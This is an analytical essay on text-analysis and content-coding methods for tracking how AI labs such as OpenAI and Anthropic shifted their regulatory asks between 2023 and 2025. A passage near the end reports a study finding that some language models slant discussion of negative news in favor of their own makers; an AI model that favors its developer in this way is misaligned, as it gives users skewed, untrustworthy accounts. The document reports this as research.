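If a company uses "risk" 30 times in a 3,000-word letter and 45 times in a 9,000-word submission, the count has risen by half but the rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per 1,000 words. The rate measures only salience, because a company that argues at length against licensing can use "licence" as often as one that argues for it.

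*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in text OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. It covers 424 articles from the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website and 30 publications. The study groups related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" count as one, and tracks each concept by year.

Safety and risk dominate both collections, while ethics is rare. Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8 percent) contain any form of the word "ethics", and the article that uses it most does so in the previous job title of a newly hired executive. The word is more common in research papers and reports, appearing in 31 of 180 publications (17 percent). All 30 publications in the final collection come from those 31, so the final collection can't be used to measure how common the word is.

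Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary", but their yearly counts don't support "increasingly". They counted one mention of ethics in 2023, seven in 2024 and three in the first part of 2025, and never more than two in any earlier year. This row of their table may also count articles by mistake, while the other rows count mentions. It adds up to 16, the number of articles that use the word, but when they read those articles they found that 11 used it once and five used it two or three times, which makes at least 21 mentions.

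### "Safe", "risk" and "governance" at OpenAI

The same table appears to show a collapse in safety language in 2025. We calculated the last three columns ourselves, assuming that the collection covers seven months of 2025 and that OpenAI would have continued at the same pace.

| Concept | 2023 | 2024 | To July 2025 | Raw change from 2024 | 2025 at a full-year pace | Adjusted change from 2024 | Adjusted change from 2023 |
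|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 384 | 687 | 322 | −53% | 552 | −20% | +44% |
| Risk | 203 | 386 | 199 | −48% | 341 | −12% | +68% |
| Governance | 33 | 18 | 5 | −72% | 9 | −52% | −74% |

Most of the apparent fall in "safe" and "risk" comes from comparing seven months of 2025 with a full twelve-month year. The choice of baseline matters even more, because OpenAI used both words more often in 2025 than in 2023, the year of Altman's first Senate testimony. "Governance" fell on every comparison, but it appeared only five times in 2025, so one more article could change the result.

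The next correction is for the number of articles, which Wilfley and colleagues don't give by year. We can still work out how much it could matter. Suppose that OpenAI published 100 web articles in 2024. The changes in mentions per article would then be:

| Articles to July 2025 | Safe | Risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (slower pace) | No change | +10% | −41% |
| 58 (same pace) | −19% | −11% | −52% |
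| 90 (faster pace) | −48% | −43% | −69% |

So OpenAI may have written as much about safety per article as before, or only half as much. The only partial clue is the number of News posts that OpenAI tagged "Safety", which was 13 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 11 by the middle of 2025. By this measure, OpenAI does not appear to have been dropping the subject. Dividing the word counts by these numbers would be wrong, because the word counts cover every article on the site, not just the tagged ones. OpenAI also changes its tags, and it relabelled a February 2023 post from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

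Even exact totals would not show whether the labs' policy positions changed, because most of the collection consists of news and research posts, not requests to government. OpenAI could have kept the same emphasis on safety on its website while proposing voluntary tests in place of compulsory ones in its submission to the White House.

### Modal verbs and hedges

Softening often shows in small changes of wording. A researcher can list terms of obligation ("must", "shall", "required"), terms of possibility ("may", "could") and hedges ("where appropriate", "aim to"), then count how often they appear in a document and calculate the share that express obligation. A document with 30 terms of obligation and 20 weaker ones would score 60 percent. If a later document of the same kind scores 40 percent, its language is softer.

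This count works badly when a lab softens a request by other means. Amodei's 2023 phrase "should have to pass" and Anthropic's 2025 phrase "should be required to test" each contain one "should" and one expression of obligation, so they would score about the same, although the later request was conditional and set no pass mark. The count also doesn't capture who bears the duty. "Congress must require safety tests" and "Congress must remove barriers" get the same score.

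Routine text cleaning can also remove evidence of softening. Researchers often remove "stop words", very common words such as "the", and standard lists tend to include "should" and "not". Many also convert everything to lower case, which makes the month of May look the same as the verb "may". This is a problem here because Altman's two Senate hearings were both in May. Wilfley and colleagues did both kinds of cleaning, which is reasonable for counting subjects but makes the text unsuitable for detecting softening. According to *The Nuts and Bolts of Party Congress Research*, such cleaning is common and uncontroversial in computer science and linguistics but could have substantive implications for models that scale political texts.

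A much slower alternative to counting verbs is to read a document clause by clause and ask what it demands, encourages or allows. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) applies this approach, called affordance analysis, to OpenAI's safety framework and reaches the conclusion in its title.

### Weighted log-odds

A researcher who picks the words in advance may miss the ones that changed most. A weighted log-odds comparison takes two sets of documents, such as a lab's filings from 2023 and 2025, and ranks every word by how strongly it is associated with one set or the other.

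Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, tested several ways of finding the words that distinguish two parties, using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate for each word from the other's, very common words ranked highest, so "to" looked Democratic and "the" looked Republican. When they used ratios, rare words ranked highest. Republicans' odds of saying "April" were 7.4 times Democrats', compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby". Removing stop words would not have solved the problem, and would have deleted "her", which was important in that debate.

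Their solution allows for how uncertain each difference is. For any one word:

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

- **y₁ and y₂** are the number of times the word appears in the first and second set.
- **n₁ and n₂** are the total number of words in each set.
- **a** is a small number of imaginary extra uses of the word, added to both sets. It can be larger for words that are common in general.
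- **A** is the sum of the a values for all words.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.
- **δ** is the difference in log-odds, which is positive if the word is more typical of the first set.
- **z** is that difference divided by its approximate standard error. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance, if the model is right.

Adding imaginary uses of each word pulls its estimated difference between groups towards zero, so a rare word needs strong evidence to stand out. When Monroe and colleagues ranked the words by z-score, the lists made political sense, with Republicans talking about the baby and Democrats about women and their right to choose.

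We can apply the same formula to OpenAI's figures by treating the nine concepts in the published table as the entire vocabulary and setting *a* close to zero. These concepts total 850 mentions in 2023, 1,357 in 2024 and 675 in 2025. For "governance" in 2023 against 2024, δ = ln(33/817) − ln(18/1,339) = 1.10, and z is about 3.8. For 2024 against 2025, δ is 0.59 and z is only 1.2. Because this method compares "governance" with the other eight concepts in the same articles, neither the partial year of data nor the number of articles distorts the result.

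The clear fall in "governance" therefore came between 2023 and 2024, and Biden was president throughout both years. The further fall in 2025 could be chance. The earlier fall is also less certain than a z of 3.8 suggests, because the formula treats every mention as independent, and one long article could supply a dozen of the 33. Some mentions in 2023 may also refer to OpenAI's own governance, since the company replaced its board that November.

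### Topic models and phrase clusters

A topic model finds the subjects in a large collection of documents without a predefined list of words. It ignores word order and represents each topic as a set of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics. An algorithm looks for the topics and mixtures that best account for the actual word counts. Words that tend to occur together, such as "grid", "permits" and "gigawatts", end up in one topic.

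A topic model might classify 40 percent of a submission as energy and 10 percent as safety testing. These shares are useful for tracking how much attention each topic gets, but they depend on how many topics the researcher chooses and what they name them. They don't reveal a company's position, because letters for and against SB 1047 would share most of their vocabulary. Monroe and colleagues used a topic model only to find the abortion speeches, then compared how the parties spoke within that topic. It would make sense to isolate the labs' safety passages in the same way before comparing their wording. Otherwise the new pages on energy in the 2025 submissions would obscure any difference in how the labs wrote about safety.

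Wilfley and colleagues extracted two- and three-word phrases and used a small language model to turn each into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The HDBSCAN algorithm then found dense groups of vectors, which the researchers named by hand. The groups for safety engineering, governance, security and transparency overlapped in OpenAI's web articles but were more distinct in its publications. The researchers infer that OpenAI combines many different concerns into a single idea of "AI safety" when it addresses the public.

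That may be right, but their evidence is a two-dimensional chart of vectors with hundreds of dimensions, and groups that overlap on the chart could be far apart in the full space. The method, as they describe it, also encodes each phrase by itself, so "safety testing" would get the same vector in 2019 and 2025. The clusters can therefore show that OpenAI used the phrase more often, but not that its meaning changed.

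### Wordscores and Wordfish

Political scientists use text scaling to place party programs on a line from left to right. For AI companies, the line might run from compulsory to voluntary rules.

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced Wordscores, a method that starts from reference texts whose positions are already known. Suppose one reference text strongly favors compulsory rules and scores +1, while another strongly opposes them and scores −1. Each word then gets a score of (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the word's shares of all words in the first and second texts. If "licence" appears four times per thousand words in the first text and once in the second, its score is 3/5, or 0.6. A new document's score is the average of its words' scores, counting each word as often as it appears.

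A word that appears in only one reference text scores +1 or −1, however trivial it is, and a word that appears in neither gets no score. With reference texts from spring 2023, "DeepSeek" would be ignored in the 2025 submissions, though Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the company to support their requests. Monroe and colleagues also found that very common words have too much influence on the final scores.

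Wordfish needs no reference texts. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts*, designed it to estimate parties' positions in one or more elections, and demonstrated it on German parties from 1990 to 2005. The model is:

yᵢⱼ ~ Poisson(λᵢⱼ), with ln λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

- **yᵢⱼ** is the number of times word j appears in document i. The symbol ~ means that this count follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of separate events.
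- **λᵢⱼ** is the expected value of that count.
- **αᵢ** allows for the length of document i.
- **ψⱼ** allows for how common word j is overall.
- **βⱼ** measures how strongly word j separates the documents, and in which direction.
- **θᵢ** is the position of document i on the line, which is what the researcher wants to know.

Only the word counts are known at the start. The software guesses the document values (α and θ), finds the word values (ψ and β) that best fit the counts, uses those to improve the document values, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Suppose that "licence" has a β of −0.8 and a lab moves from θ = −1 to θ = +1. In a document of the same length, the expected number of uses is multiplied by e^(−1.6), or about a fifth.

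Benoit (2014) describes several problems with Wordfish in *Day 6*, a set of lecture slides. The model treats words as independent, but some words come in fixed combinations such as "carbon tax", and speakers repeat themselves for effect. Partly for this reason, the usual margins of error are too small. The direction of the line is arbitrary until the researcher fixes it, and its meaning is a matter of interpretation. Wordfish finds whatever difference best separates the documents. With testimony from 2023 and written submissions from 2025, that could easily be the difference between speech and writing.

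Irrelevant passages can also shift a document's estimated position. In Benoit's example, John Gormley spoke in an Irish budget debate both as leader of the Green Party and as environment minister. After 772 words as party leader, he turned to his department's spending, and removing that passage changed the estimates. The energy and procurement sections of the labs' 2025 submissions could similarly affect estimates on a scale meant to measure support for safety rules.

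Even a well-estimated position in speech may not match what a politician or company does. *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches* (Proksch and Slapin, 2010) applied Wordfish to speeches and did not find the left-right pattern that other researchers had found in votes. For the labs, the closest equivalent to a vote is a declared position on a bill. A scale that placed OpenAI close to Anthropic in August 2024 would be hard to believe given their letters on SB 1047.

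Däubler and Benoit's method partly avoids the problem of ambiguous vocabulary. They ran a version of Wordfish on categories that people had already assigned to passages in party manifestos, rather than on the words themselves. A researcher could do the same with categories such as "supports compulsory testing", but most of the work would then be assigning the categories to passages.

### Embeddings

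A word embedding represents a word as a vector based on the words around it. To track a change in meaning, a researcher makes separate embeddings for each period, aligns them and measures how far a word has moved. The list of the word's nearest neighbors is usually easier to interpret than the distance. If "safety" was close to "extinction" in 2023 and close to "passwords" in 2025, the labs are probably using the word differently, even if they use it just as often.

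Embeddings need a lot of text, because the software learns a word's meaning from many different examples. OpenAI's five mentions of "governance" in 2025 are far too few. Newer language models can produce a vector for each occurrence, which helps with smaller collections, but with only five occurrences it's better to read them.

### What else changes the numbers

"Policy" has two unrelated meanings in OpenAI's articles. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. OpenAI used "policy" 143 times on its website in 2017, mostly in this technical sense, and 122 times in 2024, when phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals" had become common. Someone who counted only the word would think OpenAI wrote more about government in 2017 than in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues noticed the change in meaning by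 looking at the neighboring words.

"Safe" is harder to separate because its meanings overlap. It can refer to human extinction, a chatbot's replies to children, or the reliability of a product. It also appears in names. OpenAI's uses rose from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019 and then fell to 27, and much of that spike may come from Safety Gym, a set of training environments it released in 2019. Each mention of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024 also adds one to the count. A lab could write less about catastrophe and more about parental controls without changing its total for "safe".

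The mix of documents also changes over time. A company that launches many products in a year will publish many pages about testing them. A new speechwriter or law firm may prefer "should" to "must" even if no one at the company has changed their mind, and readers usually can't tell who drafted a document.

The biggest problem in applying these methods to frontier labs is the small number of comparable documents. OpenAI submitted one comment to the NTIA in 2023 and one response to the Action Plan RFI in 2025. Because each contains thousands of words, software can report very precise differences between them, even with a sample of only two documents. Proksch and Slapin (2009), in *How to Avoid Pitfalls in Statistical Analysis of Political Texts*, used simulations to study how the number and length of texts affect Wordfish estimates. A researcher with one document per company per year should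 run a similar simulation before trusting the results.

### A sounder design

A good study would start with documents of the same kind, such as the written comments to the NTIA and the RFI. Similar collections already exist for other consultations. *corpora of ai discourse 2020 2024*, from Aalto University, includes 128 responses from companies, civil society, public bodies and research organizations to the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The researcher should fix the word list in advance, divide every count by the length of the text, and analyze safety passages separately from those on energy or procurement.

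The study also needs a comparison group of organizations that answered both consultations but do not train frontier models. Suppose OpenAI's rate of obligation words fell from 3.0 to 1.5 per thousand, while the comparison group's fell from 2.8 to 2.0. The group's fall of 0.8 roughly estimates the effect of the new question and the new government. The remaining 0.7 would be specific to OpenAI, though with so few documents it could reflect chance differences in drafting.

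Finally, people should check a random sample of the words in context, without knowing the company or the year. Suppose a lab uses "safe" ten times per thousand words in both 2023 and 2025, but readers find that the share of uses concerning catastrophic risk fell from 60 to 40 percent. The rate for that meaning has fallen by a third, from six to four per thousand words, but the plain count would show no change.

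## Classifying positions with human coders and language models

Someone has to read a passage to decide whether a lab supports or opposes a regulation, because a word count can't show this. Researchers usually use content analysis to make such decisions consistently. They write rules for sorting text, have several people apply them separately, and check how often those people agree. Language models can sort text much faster, but they make their own errors.

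### From text to codes

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the unit that coders will judge, such as a document, a paragraph or a single ask. A whole submission is too large for studying asks, because a lab can support federal testing and oppose state rules in the same letter.
2. Write a codebook that defines each code and settles hard cases. For example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* fails IBM on external red-teaming. IBM had hired another company to do it but didn't publish how the work was done. A coder without a rule about evidence might have given it a pass.
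3. Train the coders on documents outside the study, fix the rules that confuse them, then freeze the codebook.
4. Have at least two people code the same passages independently, a step that Leach and Zhu both skipped.
5. Measure their agreement before they discuss anything.
6. Resolve the disputes, by discussion or with a third coder, and keep the original codes so that readers can see which passages were contested.

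*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a codebook format that both people and models can follow. Each entry has a label, a short definition, notes on what does and doesn't belong, and examples of both. Halterman and Keith point out that one project on protests counts rallies in support of a cause, while another excludes them. "Licensing" is just as ambiguous, because coders might disagree about whether it includes the compulsory tests that Amodei proposed in 2023.

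### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders will agree on some passages by luck, especially when most passages belong in one category. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that coders actually had with the disagreement expected if their labels were shuffled at random:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) gives the calculation for various kinds of data, starting with two coders and a yes-or-no judgment.

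Suppose that two coders read ten passages and label each request compulsory (C) or voluntary (V).

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | C | C | C | C | V | V | V | V | V | V |
| Coder B | C | C | C | V | C | V | V | V | V | V |

They disagree on two of the ten passages, so Dₒ is 2/10, or 0.20. Between them they used C eight times and V twelve times. If we draw two of those 20 labels at random, the chance that they differ is (2 × 8 × 12) / (20 × 19), or 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.505, or 0.60.

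That is a poor result, even though the coders agreed 80 percent of the time. Krippendorff considers an alpha above 0.80 satisfactory and one below 0.67 too low to support conclusions (cited in Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*).

Rare codes make the problem worse. If each coder had found only one compulsory request, in different passages, they would still agree on eight of the ten passages, but Dₑ would fall to 0.19 and alpha to −0.06. Requests for licences are rare in 2025, so a study that reported only percentage agreement could look reliable even if its coders never identified the same request.

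### The Harvard study of the RFI comments

Carvão and colleagues, based at the Harvard Kennedy School, used a language model to sort all 10,068 responses to the Action Plan RFI, and they read 45 of them closely. The model assigned each response to Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society. It also chose a primary and a secondary "worldview" from six:

- Accelerationist (speed and few rules)
- Responsible AI Advocate (fairness and accountability)
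- Open AI Innovator (open models and data)
- Safety Advocate (preventing catastrophic risks)
- Public Interest AI (rights and public welfare)
- National Security Hawk (AI as a strategic asset)

The researchers first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched for about 99 percent of institution types and about 85 percent of worldviews. The researchers chose Gemini for the full analysis because it cost much less. They discarded 485 responses that it flagged as unserious, off-topic or too vague. After a few manual corrections, they had 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

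They found that large technology firms broadly favored light regulation, but that Anthropic was a "notable exception" in arguing for safety. The table shows where they place eight of the 16 in their written analysis.

| Company | Worldviews |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accelerationist |
| Meta | Accelerationist, Open AI Innovator |
| Google | Responsible AI Advocate, but Accelerationist on state laws |
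| Microsoft | Responsible AI Advocate, National Security Hawk |
| Anthropic | Safety Advocate, National Security Hawk |
| Amazon | Accelerationist, National Security Hawk |
| IBM | Responsible AI Advocate, Open AI Innovator |
| Intel | Responsible AI Advocate, Open AI Innovator, Safety Advocate |

Intel shares the safety label with Anthropic, but mainly because it promotes security features in hardware. The study is useful for showing where companies stood in March 2025, but it's a much weaker measure of what they wanted.

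The agreement figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. About 97 percent of the retained responses are from Civil Society, so a model that gave every response that label would nearly always be right. If both models assigned the three groups in the same proportions as the final dataset, 99 percent agreement would mean an alpha of about 0.81. That is still satisfactory, but the task was easy because the prompt listed the 16 Big Tech firms by name and let the model see the filename, which often identified the sender.

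The 85 percent is harder to interpret, because each response has two worldview labels and the study doesn't explain what counted as a match. If the models only had to share one label, random picks from the six worldviews would match 60 percent of the time, and the chance-corrected figure would be about 0.63. If the primary labels had to match, it would be about 0.82. Both calculations assume that the six worldviews are equally common, which they surely aren't.

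When two models disagree about a label with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so 85 percent agreement implies an average error rate of at least 7.5 percent. The error rate could be higher, because the models can also agree on a wrong label. To measure accuracy, the researchers would need a sample that people had coded independently, and they report none. They also appear to have measured agreement before adding counterexamples and rules to the prompt, so the figures may not describe the final version.

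That final prompt encourages both models to make the same mistakes. It tells them not to rely on key phrases alone but then lists typical phrases for each worldview, including "compete with China" and "maintain global dominance" for Accelerationist. A later rule assigns National Security Hawk to any comment that emphasizes American leadership in international competition. A lab that wrote about beating China could get either label, and neither would show whether it wanted binding rules.

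The rule for hawks classifies positions by their framing. It would group Amodei's 2023 case for strict domestic standards with OpenAI's 2025 case for relief from state laws, because both cite competition with China. It would also apply to much of the language that labs borrowed from the RFI.

Even in its close reading, the study describes Anthropic as advocating mandatory evaluations, although the sentence it quotes makes them conditional on evidence of critical risks. Because the study covers only 2025, it can't show that OpenAI became an accelerationist or that Anthropic had always been a safety advocate. Running the same prompt on the 2023 NTIA comments would add earlier data, but mostly on framing.

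### An instrument for scoring policies

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate tool that scores a policy from 0 to 100 on five subjects: national security, safety and security, antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. Each subject has a weighted list of components. For instance, testing requirements make up 25 percent of the safety and security score, and whistleblower protections make up 10 percent.

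The software divides a policy into overlapping chunks of 200 words. An embedding model turns each chunk and each of 31 component definitions into a vector. The software then measures how similar every chunk is to every definition and keeps the highest score for each component. The team built the software using 91 policies and interviews with 24 experts. For 73 of those policies, the highest score was in the subject under which the team had filed the policy. The team then tried the software on 883 American government documents.

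The code is public, so a researcher could run it on the labs' submissions. But the scores would not show the labs' positions, because the tool doesn't distinguish between promoting something, restricting it and exempting someone from it. A letter against compulsory testing could score as high on testing as a letter in favor. The tool also measures salience poorly because it keeps only the best-matching chunk, so one paragraph on testing in a 15-page submission could score as high as 15 pages on the subject.

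The tool also does poorly at separating safety from national security, the distinction that matters most for the labs' change of framing. The 20 policies that the team had chosen as clear examples of safety policy scored slightly higher on average on national security than on safety (54.7 against 53.3). The researchers regard this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, and they may be right. For company statements, the tool would be most useful for finding relevant passages for people to code.

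The team also gave six commercial language models the same scoring task. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Gemini 3 Pro scored antitrust at 100 and industrial policy at 2.5, whereas the new tool scored them at about 50 and 39. Without human scores for comparison, we can't tell which is more accurate.

### How language models go wrong

Small coding errors can add up to a false finding. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies using 18 language models, then compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, though newer models may do better. On ideology and framing, the tasks most like coding a lab's statements, the error rate exceeded 65 percent for some set-ups.

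Researchers can also get the answer they want by trying different prompts. With a few paraphrases and a choice of models, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect. Researchers should fix the model and prompt in advance. Careful wording won't solve the problem by itself, since prompt choices explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

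Human "gold" labels, which the researcher treats as the correct answers, are a better safeguard. In the same tests, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 percent, while mixing human and model labels without a statistical correction produced 30 to 40 percent. People should assign gold labels before seeing the model's output. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, used language models to help classify material, "subject to human review". Such review catches obvious mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen the model's answer may be inclined to accept it.

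A company's reputation can influence how coders classify its statements. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, sometimes adding a party's name. The Green Party's name made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call the same statement positive. The name of the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. Human coders in the original experiment reacted only to those two parties' names, but the models also reacted to those of the center-left and center-right parties. A model that has read thousands of articles about Anthropic's concern for safety could similarly interpret a vague sentence from the company as support for regulation.

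A language model used as a coder may be made by one of the companies under study. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable to their own makers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect was 0.15 for xAI, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Discussing a negative news story is a different task from applying a codebook, so the bias in coding may be smaller or larger.

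Masking company names should reduce both problems. Finke and Casper also had models grade the answers without telling them whose model had written each one, and found no favoritism. But policy submissions are difficult to mask because the coder or model may recognize "Claude" or a famous phrase, so researchers should also replace product names and ask coders to guess the company. The masking has failed if coders who guess correctly assign different codes from those who don't.

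Taking a majority vote across repeated runs removes random variation in a model's answers but not consistent mistakes. *Fact or Fiction?* (2024) suggests this method because answers vary even under controlled settings. In ten runs by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, Meta's Llama models gave almost identical answers each time, yet the best model's alpha with human coders was only 0.56, and majority voting didn't improve it.

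Finally, companies update and retire models. The newest models in Finke and Casper's study were the least biased towards their makers, so someone who coded the 2023 documents with an older model and the 2025 documents with a newer one could mistake a difference between the models for a change in the labs' positions. The same model version should code the documents from both years, in random order. Halterman and Keith used models with downloadable weights so that others could repeat the work, though these small models had trouble following codebooks without further training.

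There is little reason to take these risks when coding the labs' own documents. Five companies and two consultations produce about ten main documents, which two people can code by hand. Models are more useful for a large comparison group, such as the thousands of other organizations that answered the RFI.

### A codebook for 2023 and 2025

The codebook below uses the single ask as its unit, covers safety rules for frontier models and records framing in a separate field.

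| Field | Codes | Rule for hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Company proposed it; company agreed when asked | A bare "yes" to a senator is agreement |
| Position | Support; oppose; silent | Code silence only after reading the whole document |
| Instrument | Licence; test the model must pass; test the developer must run; disclosure; other | If nothing follows from a bad result, the developer only has to run the test |
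| Who is bound | Developers; states; federal agencies; nobody | Code the party with the duty, not the one that benefits |
| Trigger | Computing power; capability; any new model; not stated | A trigger is a fact about the model |
| Strength | Compulsory; compulsory after a finding; voluntary | Use "after a finding" if someone must first establish that the rule is needed |
| Enforcer | New agency; existing agency; courts; not stated | Don't infer one from other documents |
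| Framing | Public safety; national security; competition with China; economic growth | Code every reason given |

Anthropic's statements on testing make a good trial because the company supported a binding rule in both 2023 and 2025. In July 2023, Amodei testified that new models "should have to pass" safety tests. In March 2025, Anthropic said that, given evidence of critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test" for them. A masked version of the 2025 passage would have to replace the company's name.

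| Field | July 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Company proposed it | Company proposed it |
| Position | Support | Support |
| Instrument | Test the model must pass | Test the developer must run |
| Who is bound | Developers | Developers |
| Trigger | Any new model | Not stated |
| Strength | Compulsory | Compulsory after a finding |
| Enforcer | Existing agency (NIST) | Not stated |
| Framing | Public safety, national security | National security |

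The codes show a substantive change without a change of position. The differences in instrument and strength are the best evidence because they come from what Anthropic wrote, while the differences in trigger and enforcer come partly from what it left out. Two coders could still disagree about strength if one treated "evidence of critical risks" as a trigger. The codebook settles this by counting only facts about a particular model as triggers.

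The choice of documents affects the result as much as the choice of codes. Most of the change in strength would disappear if the baseline were Anthropic's more cautious comment of June 2023. Classifying the documents by the Harvard study's six worldviews would probably show no change at all, since Anthropic could qualify as a Safety Advocate and a National Security Hawk in both years.

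## Telling a change of framing from a change of substance

Researchers use a codebook to turn each statement into a row of codes, but they also need a rule for interpreting differences between rows. Without one, two people can read the same pair of documents and disagree about whether a lab has retreated from a position or only reworded it.

### The decision test

Write both statements as asks, recording the instrument, who is bound, the trigger, the strength and the enforcer for each. Then answer these questions in order:

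1. Does the later document contain the ask at all? If it doesn't, check what else the company said in the same months. If the company rejected the ask, the change is substantive. If it neither withdrew nor repeated the ask, only the salience has changed.
2. Did any of the five fields become weaker? If so, the change is substantive, whatever happened to the reasons.
3. Do all five fields match while the reasons differ? If so, the company has reframed the same ask.

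Strengthening a field is also a substantive change, and a single revision can strengthen one field while weakening another. Suppose a lab first supports requiring a licence for the largest models and later supports requiring published safety reports for all models. The instrument is weaker, but the trigger is broader. A coder should record both changes because there is no common unit for comparing them.

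An empty field doesn't necessarily mean that a lab's position has weakened. Anthropic had earlier suggested NIST as the overseer for compulsory tests and named no overseer in 2025, but it may simply not have repeated the suggestion, so this gap shouldn't decide whether the change was one of framing or substance.

### Four verdicts

| Case | Fields that weakened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing proposals, July 2023 to March 2025 | Instrument and strength | Substantive change, with some reframing |
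| OpenAI's move from a licence to a voluntary partnership, May 2023 to March 2025 | Instrument, strength and enforcer | Substantive change |
| The labs' agreements with the renamed AI Safety Institute, August 2024 to May 2026 | None on the public record | Reframing for the labs, but a narrower mandate for the institute |
| Anthropic's deleted commitments, early 2025 | None | Temporary change of salience |

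Anthropic's proposals changed in substance as well as framing. The company wanted testing in both years and described it in 2025 as a matter of national security, but the 2025 request was conditional and no longer required models to pass, so two fields had weakened. The case for calling the change a reframing is much stronger if the baseline is Anthropic's comment of June 2023.

The phrase "national security" can describe either a reason for testing or a limit on what the tests cover. Anthropic proposed tests for national security risks only, which left out the bias and misinformation that Amodei's tests could have covered. If it had argued that developers should test for bias because biased systems endanger national security, it would have been making the same request for a new reason.

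OpenAI's change is substantive however a researcher pairs its 2023 and 2025 requests. Unlike the 2023 licence, the 2025 partnership left companies free to build and release models without joining, and the safety tests were now optional. Preemption is best coded as a new request, separate from either pair, because it would bind the states. On licensing alone, OpenAI's March 2025 letter shows only a change of salience, since it doesn't mention the subject. In May, Altman rejected the idea of requiring approval before release, which made the change on licensing substantive too.

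The AI Safety Institute differs from the other cases because the government changed its name, and the labs only had agreements with it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to evaluate and reduce safety risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulations "used under the guise of national security".

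The agreements continued after the center was renamed. In May 2026 CAISI made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that those with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, and its core function had stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. For the labs, this looks like a change of framing, but that conclusion is provisional because the announcements and press reports don't give the full terms, and the government had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Trump's Action Plan.

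The center's own mandate changed more. NIST had described evaluations "across a range of risk areas", but the Commerce Department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This leaves less room to study whether a future model might escape human control, though "such as" keeps the list open. The department also told the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task NIST had not mentioned in 2024.

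By October 2026 the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but other changes to the center may matter more. That month The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Political control over the testing had increased, even if the wording of the labs' agreements had not changed.

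The same five fields describe Anthropic's deleted page, although its text was a promise rather than a request. Anthropic removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website, but co-founder Jack Clark said the company still followed them, and they were back on the page by August 2025. Without Clark's reply and the restored text, the verdict would be much less certain.

### Whether companies kept their 2023 pledges

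Researchers need evidence of conduct as well as wording, because whether a page about a commitment is still online doesn't show whether a company or government is keeping the commitment. For example, the Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements without explanation, but nothing indicated that the testing had stopped, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

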